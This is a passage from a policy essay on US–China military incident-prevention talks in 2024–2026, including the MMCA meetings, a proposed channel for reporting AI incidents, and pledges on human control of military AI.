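On 5 August 2022, days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry canceled three sets of military talks, including the MMCA meetings. At the November 2023 summit, Xi agreed to restore military contacts. MMCA officers met again in Honolulu in April 2024 and held a full annual session in Qingdao that November (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). The spy balloon crisis and three of the four close encounters described above happened during the roughly 20 months between the cancellation and the Honolulu meeting.

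By contrast, American and Soviet naval delegations kept meeting in the early 1980s after other military contacts had stopped. The one notable delay came in 1985, when the United States postponed the review for six months after a US Army major, Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany.

The suspension counts against the claim that self-interest alone keeps such contacts going, because China stopped them when a misunderstanding near Taiwan would have been most dangerous. But neither government renounced the rules in the memorandum, and their ships and aircraft continued to encounter each other, mostly without incident.

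China may also have been acting in its own interest when it canceled the talks. If Beijing believes that safety talks mainly help American forces operate near China, it could punish Washington by suspending them and lose little itself. It could also bargain over resuming them, because Washington would value them more.

The talks have continued through some disputes. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* reports that officers met in April and November 2025, a year that included several months of trade tension. But the Naval Institute article finds that China's breaks in contact have usually followed an American action concerning Taiwan. This pattern is especially dangerous for uncrewed craft, because a crisis over Taiwan could bring large numbers of them close together while the two militaries are not talking.

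The article attributes the difference from INCSEA to who is bound by the agreements. The 1972 agreement was signed on behalf of the US and Soviet governments, while the US–China documents bind only the defense ministries, and China's central leadership has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. The article suggests an agreement at the presidential level. A president's signature might make a suspension more embarrassing, but China's leaders could still order one. A more direct remedy would be a clause requiring the two sides to meet within, say, two weeks of any serious incident, regardless of other disputes.

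### The military talks of 2026

The two militaries held three meetings on safety and crisis communication in 2026:

- **Honolulu, 28–29 May.** An MMCA working group discussed how to reduce unsafe encounters. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) lists the US Coast Guard among the participants, although the encounter rules still do not cover China's coast guard.
- **Washington, 2–3 November.** A separate working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which carries the Pentagon's account, the two sides agreed on the importance of practical communication measures and discussed additional channels.
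- **Shanghai, 18–20 November.** MMCA officers held a second working group and their annual session. They reviewed how both sides had carried out the 2014 memorandum and exchanged ideas for the 2027 agenda, as China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports.

None of these accounts mentions drones, autonomous craft or AI. Neither does the Chinese defense ministry's statement on the Washington talks, in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), nor the PLA Navy's account of the Honolulu meeting.

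This silence is weak evidence about what the officers discussed, since the MMCA was designed to keep details private and the public statements are only a few paragraphs long. Officers reviewing the memorandum also had no obvious reason to raise uncrewed warships, which it appears to exclude. But neither military has used these meetings to make a public commitment about uncrewed craft.

The meetings coincided with heavy Chinese military activity in the Western Pacific. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, attributes the October and November surge to several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. The talks went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging, but they took place between two friendly summits, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

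A written agreement on military crises may follow. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China's list of results included a promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). In mid-November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration had slowed the talks. The two sides hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026), published the day after that summit, reviews the year's military contacts but does not mention a signing.

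### The channel for "super intelligence" incidents

The September visit also produced an agreement on AI. Shortly before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. According to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, the purpose is to flag incidents that threaten national security.

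Both governments then announced in writing that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House used the terms "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to AI. The difference is mostly in wording. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dislikes the word AI and uses "super intelligence" instead.

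The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent described it in a speech in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment. Neither government has announced that the channel is in operation.

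The published commitments do not define an incident, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a clash between military craft. Bessent's topics suggest that the officials were thinking mainly of powerful general-purpose models, and an AI agent that broke into a foreign network would clearly qualify. A patrol boat that fired by mistake might also threaten national security. But officials might not know in the first minutes whether AI was involved, and they could argue about it if the boat's software followed simple distance rules. A military crisis line would avoid this problem because an officer could report the shooting without first classifying its cause.

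The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

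On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. Its four points, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The declaration does not mention AI, and its most closely related commitment is a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

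The commitments differ a great deal in form:

| Subject | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How crewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet | Signed memorandum of 2014, with air rules added in 2015 | In force, but not legally binding |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreement between Biden and Xi in 2024, recorded in a White House statement | Political commitment |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Written announcements by both governments, September 2026 | Channel announced, with no sign yet that it is working |
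| Military crisis communication | Promise in China's written list, September 2026 | Memorandum under negotiation in mid-November |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account of the November talks | General principle |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remark, November 2026 | No published text |

If the two governments put a strict version of Bessent's remark into writing, it would be a major change, because current US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. A loose version would change almost nothing. Even boat B's attack in the reef example, which no person decided to make, would count as involving humans because people had set the boat's firing rules.

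### Why each side holds back

CNAS reported that China tends to want trust before verification. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao of Tsinghua University similarly argues that confidence-building on AI requires the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and thereby makes the other feel less safe. According to an essay in China-US Focus, both countries are investing faster in weapons partly because they lack trust and effective communication channels. If trust and better communication each depend on the other, the two countries may achieve neither. The sensible first steps are those that require very little trust, such as giving notice of a deployment.

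The Chinese objection to American operations near the coast is harder to overcome. In a statement after the Honolulu meeting in May, carried in The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, the PLA Navy praised effective communication between frontline troops but opposed "close-in reconnaissance" and any action that harms China's security under the pretext of freedom of navigation. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said the purpose of the meeting was to reduce "unsafe and unprofessional encounters". The disagreement behind the seat-belt objection is that the Americans saw the problem as how the two forces behave when they meet, while the Chinese also objected to the reason they meet so often.

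In 2014, Dutton saw early signs that the legal part of the dispute might fade. Chinese naval forces had begun operating in the US exclusive economic zones around Hawaii and Guam, and US forces had responded safely. But he also noted that China routinely declared parts of its own zone closed during exercises.

CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments. It also says that when the two countries held AI talks under President Biden, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips. This is an American account, but it raises a reasonable concern that a new dialogue could turn into another argument about trade. Doubts about compliance matter less for an incident channel than for a limit on weapons. A country can secretly build a banned weapon, but the main way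 to cheat on a channel is to stay silent or lie, which a country can do even if no channel exists.

Competition over AI itself adds to the mistrust. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions American accusations that China has stolen AI technology. The experts it cites still see room to cooperate on crisis management and shared cybersecurity weaknesses.

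Publicity makes it harder for both sides to admit violations. During the Cold War, the US Navy stamped papers it planned to raise at the INCSEA reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of the reviews, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a Chinese admiral is unlikely to do the same today, when a government may first learn of its pilot's misconduct from a video the other side has posted online.

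Releasing such videos has some value. The Pentagon published many images of Chinese intercepts in October 2023, and the pressure may have helped make intercepts rarer. But a government that has just denied an incident in public will find it hard to admit fault in private. Uncrewed craft record almost everything, so governments will have to choose more often between publishing a recording and sharing it privately. Because a recording that shows a rival its boat malfunctioned could also be used to embarrass that rival on television, an agreement on sharing such data would need a promise to keep it private, at least until both sides had examined it.

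### What confidence-building can achieve

The political scientist Erica Lonergan assessed the September agreement shortly before the Shenzhen summit in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026). She thinks it more useful to judge the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which at best could lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. She argues that they are not a form of arms control. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power, and they have no enforcement or verification.

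She thinks both governments want the military advantages of AI but worry about its dangers, especially where it might affect decisions about nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. China also considers AI a possible threat to the ruling party's security, a reason for caution that the United States does not share.

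Lonergan's standard is the right one for the channel, because it would be unfair to fault a telephone line for not limiting weapons. Modest measures can also be worth having if they take little effort. But CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons took "a year of grinding diplomacy", even though it required neither side to give up a weapon. Rules for uncrewed craft would require more of both sides, since they would change what boats and aircraft do every day.

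But some of these commitments are easier to verify than others. Neither side can check whether a human made a particular military decision. A communication channel is much easier to test, because one side can call without warning and measure how long the other takes to answer. Monthly test calls would show whether the equipment worked and whether somebody was on duty.

They would not show whether that person could say anything useful in a crisis, since Chinese officials may have to wait for their leaders to decide what to say, as they reportedly did during the balloon incident. The two governments could reduce this delay by authorizing their duty officers in advance to confirm a few facts, such as whether a boat is theirs and whether its operators have lost contact with it. An officer could then answer within minutes, while the leaders were still deciding what to say about the incident.
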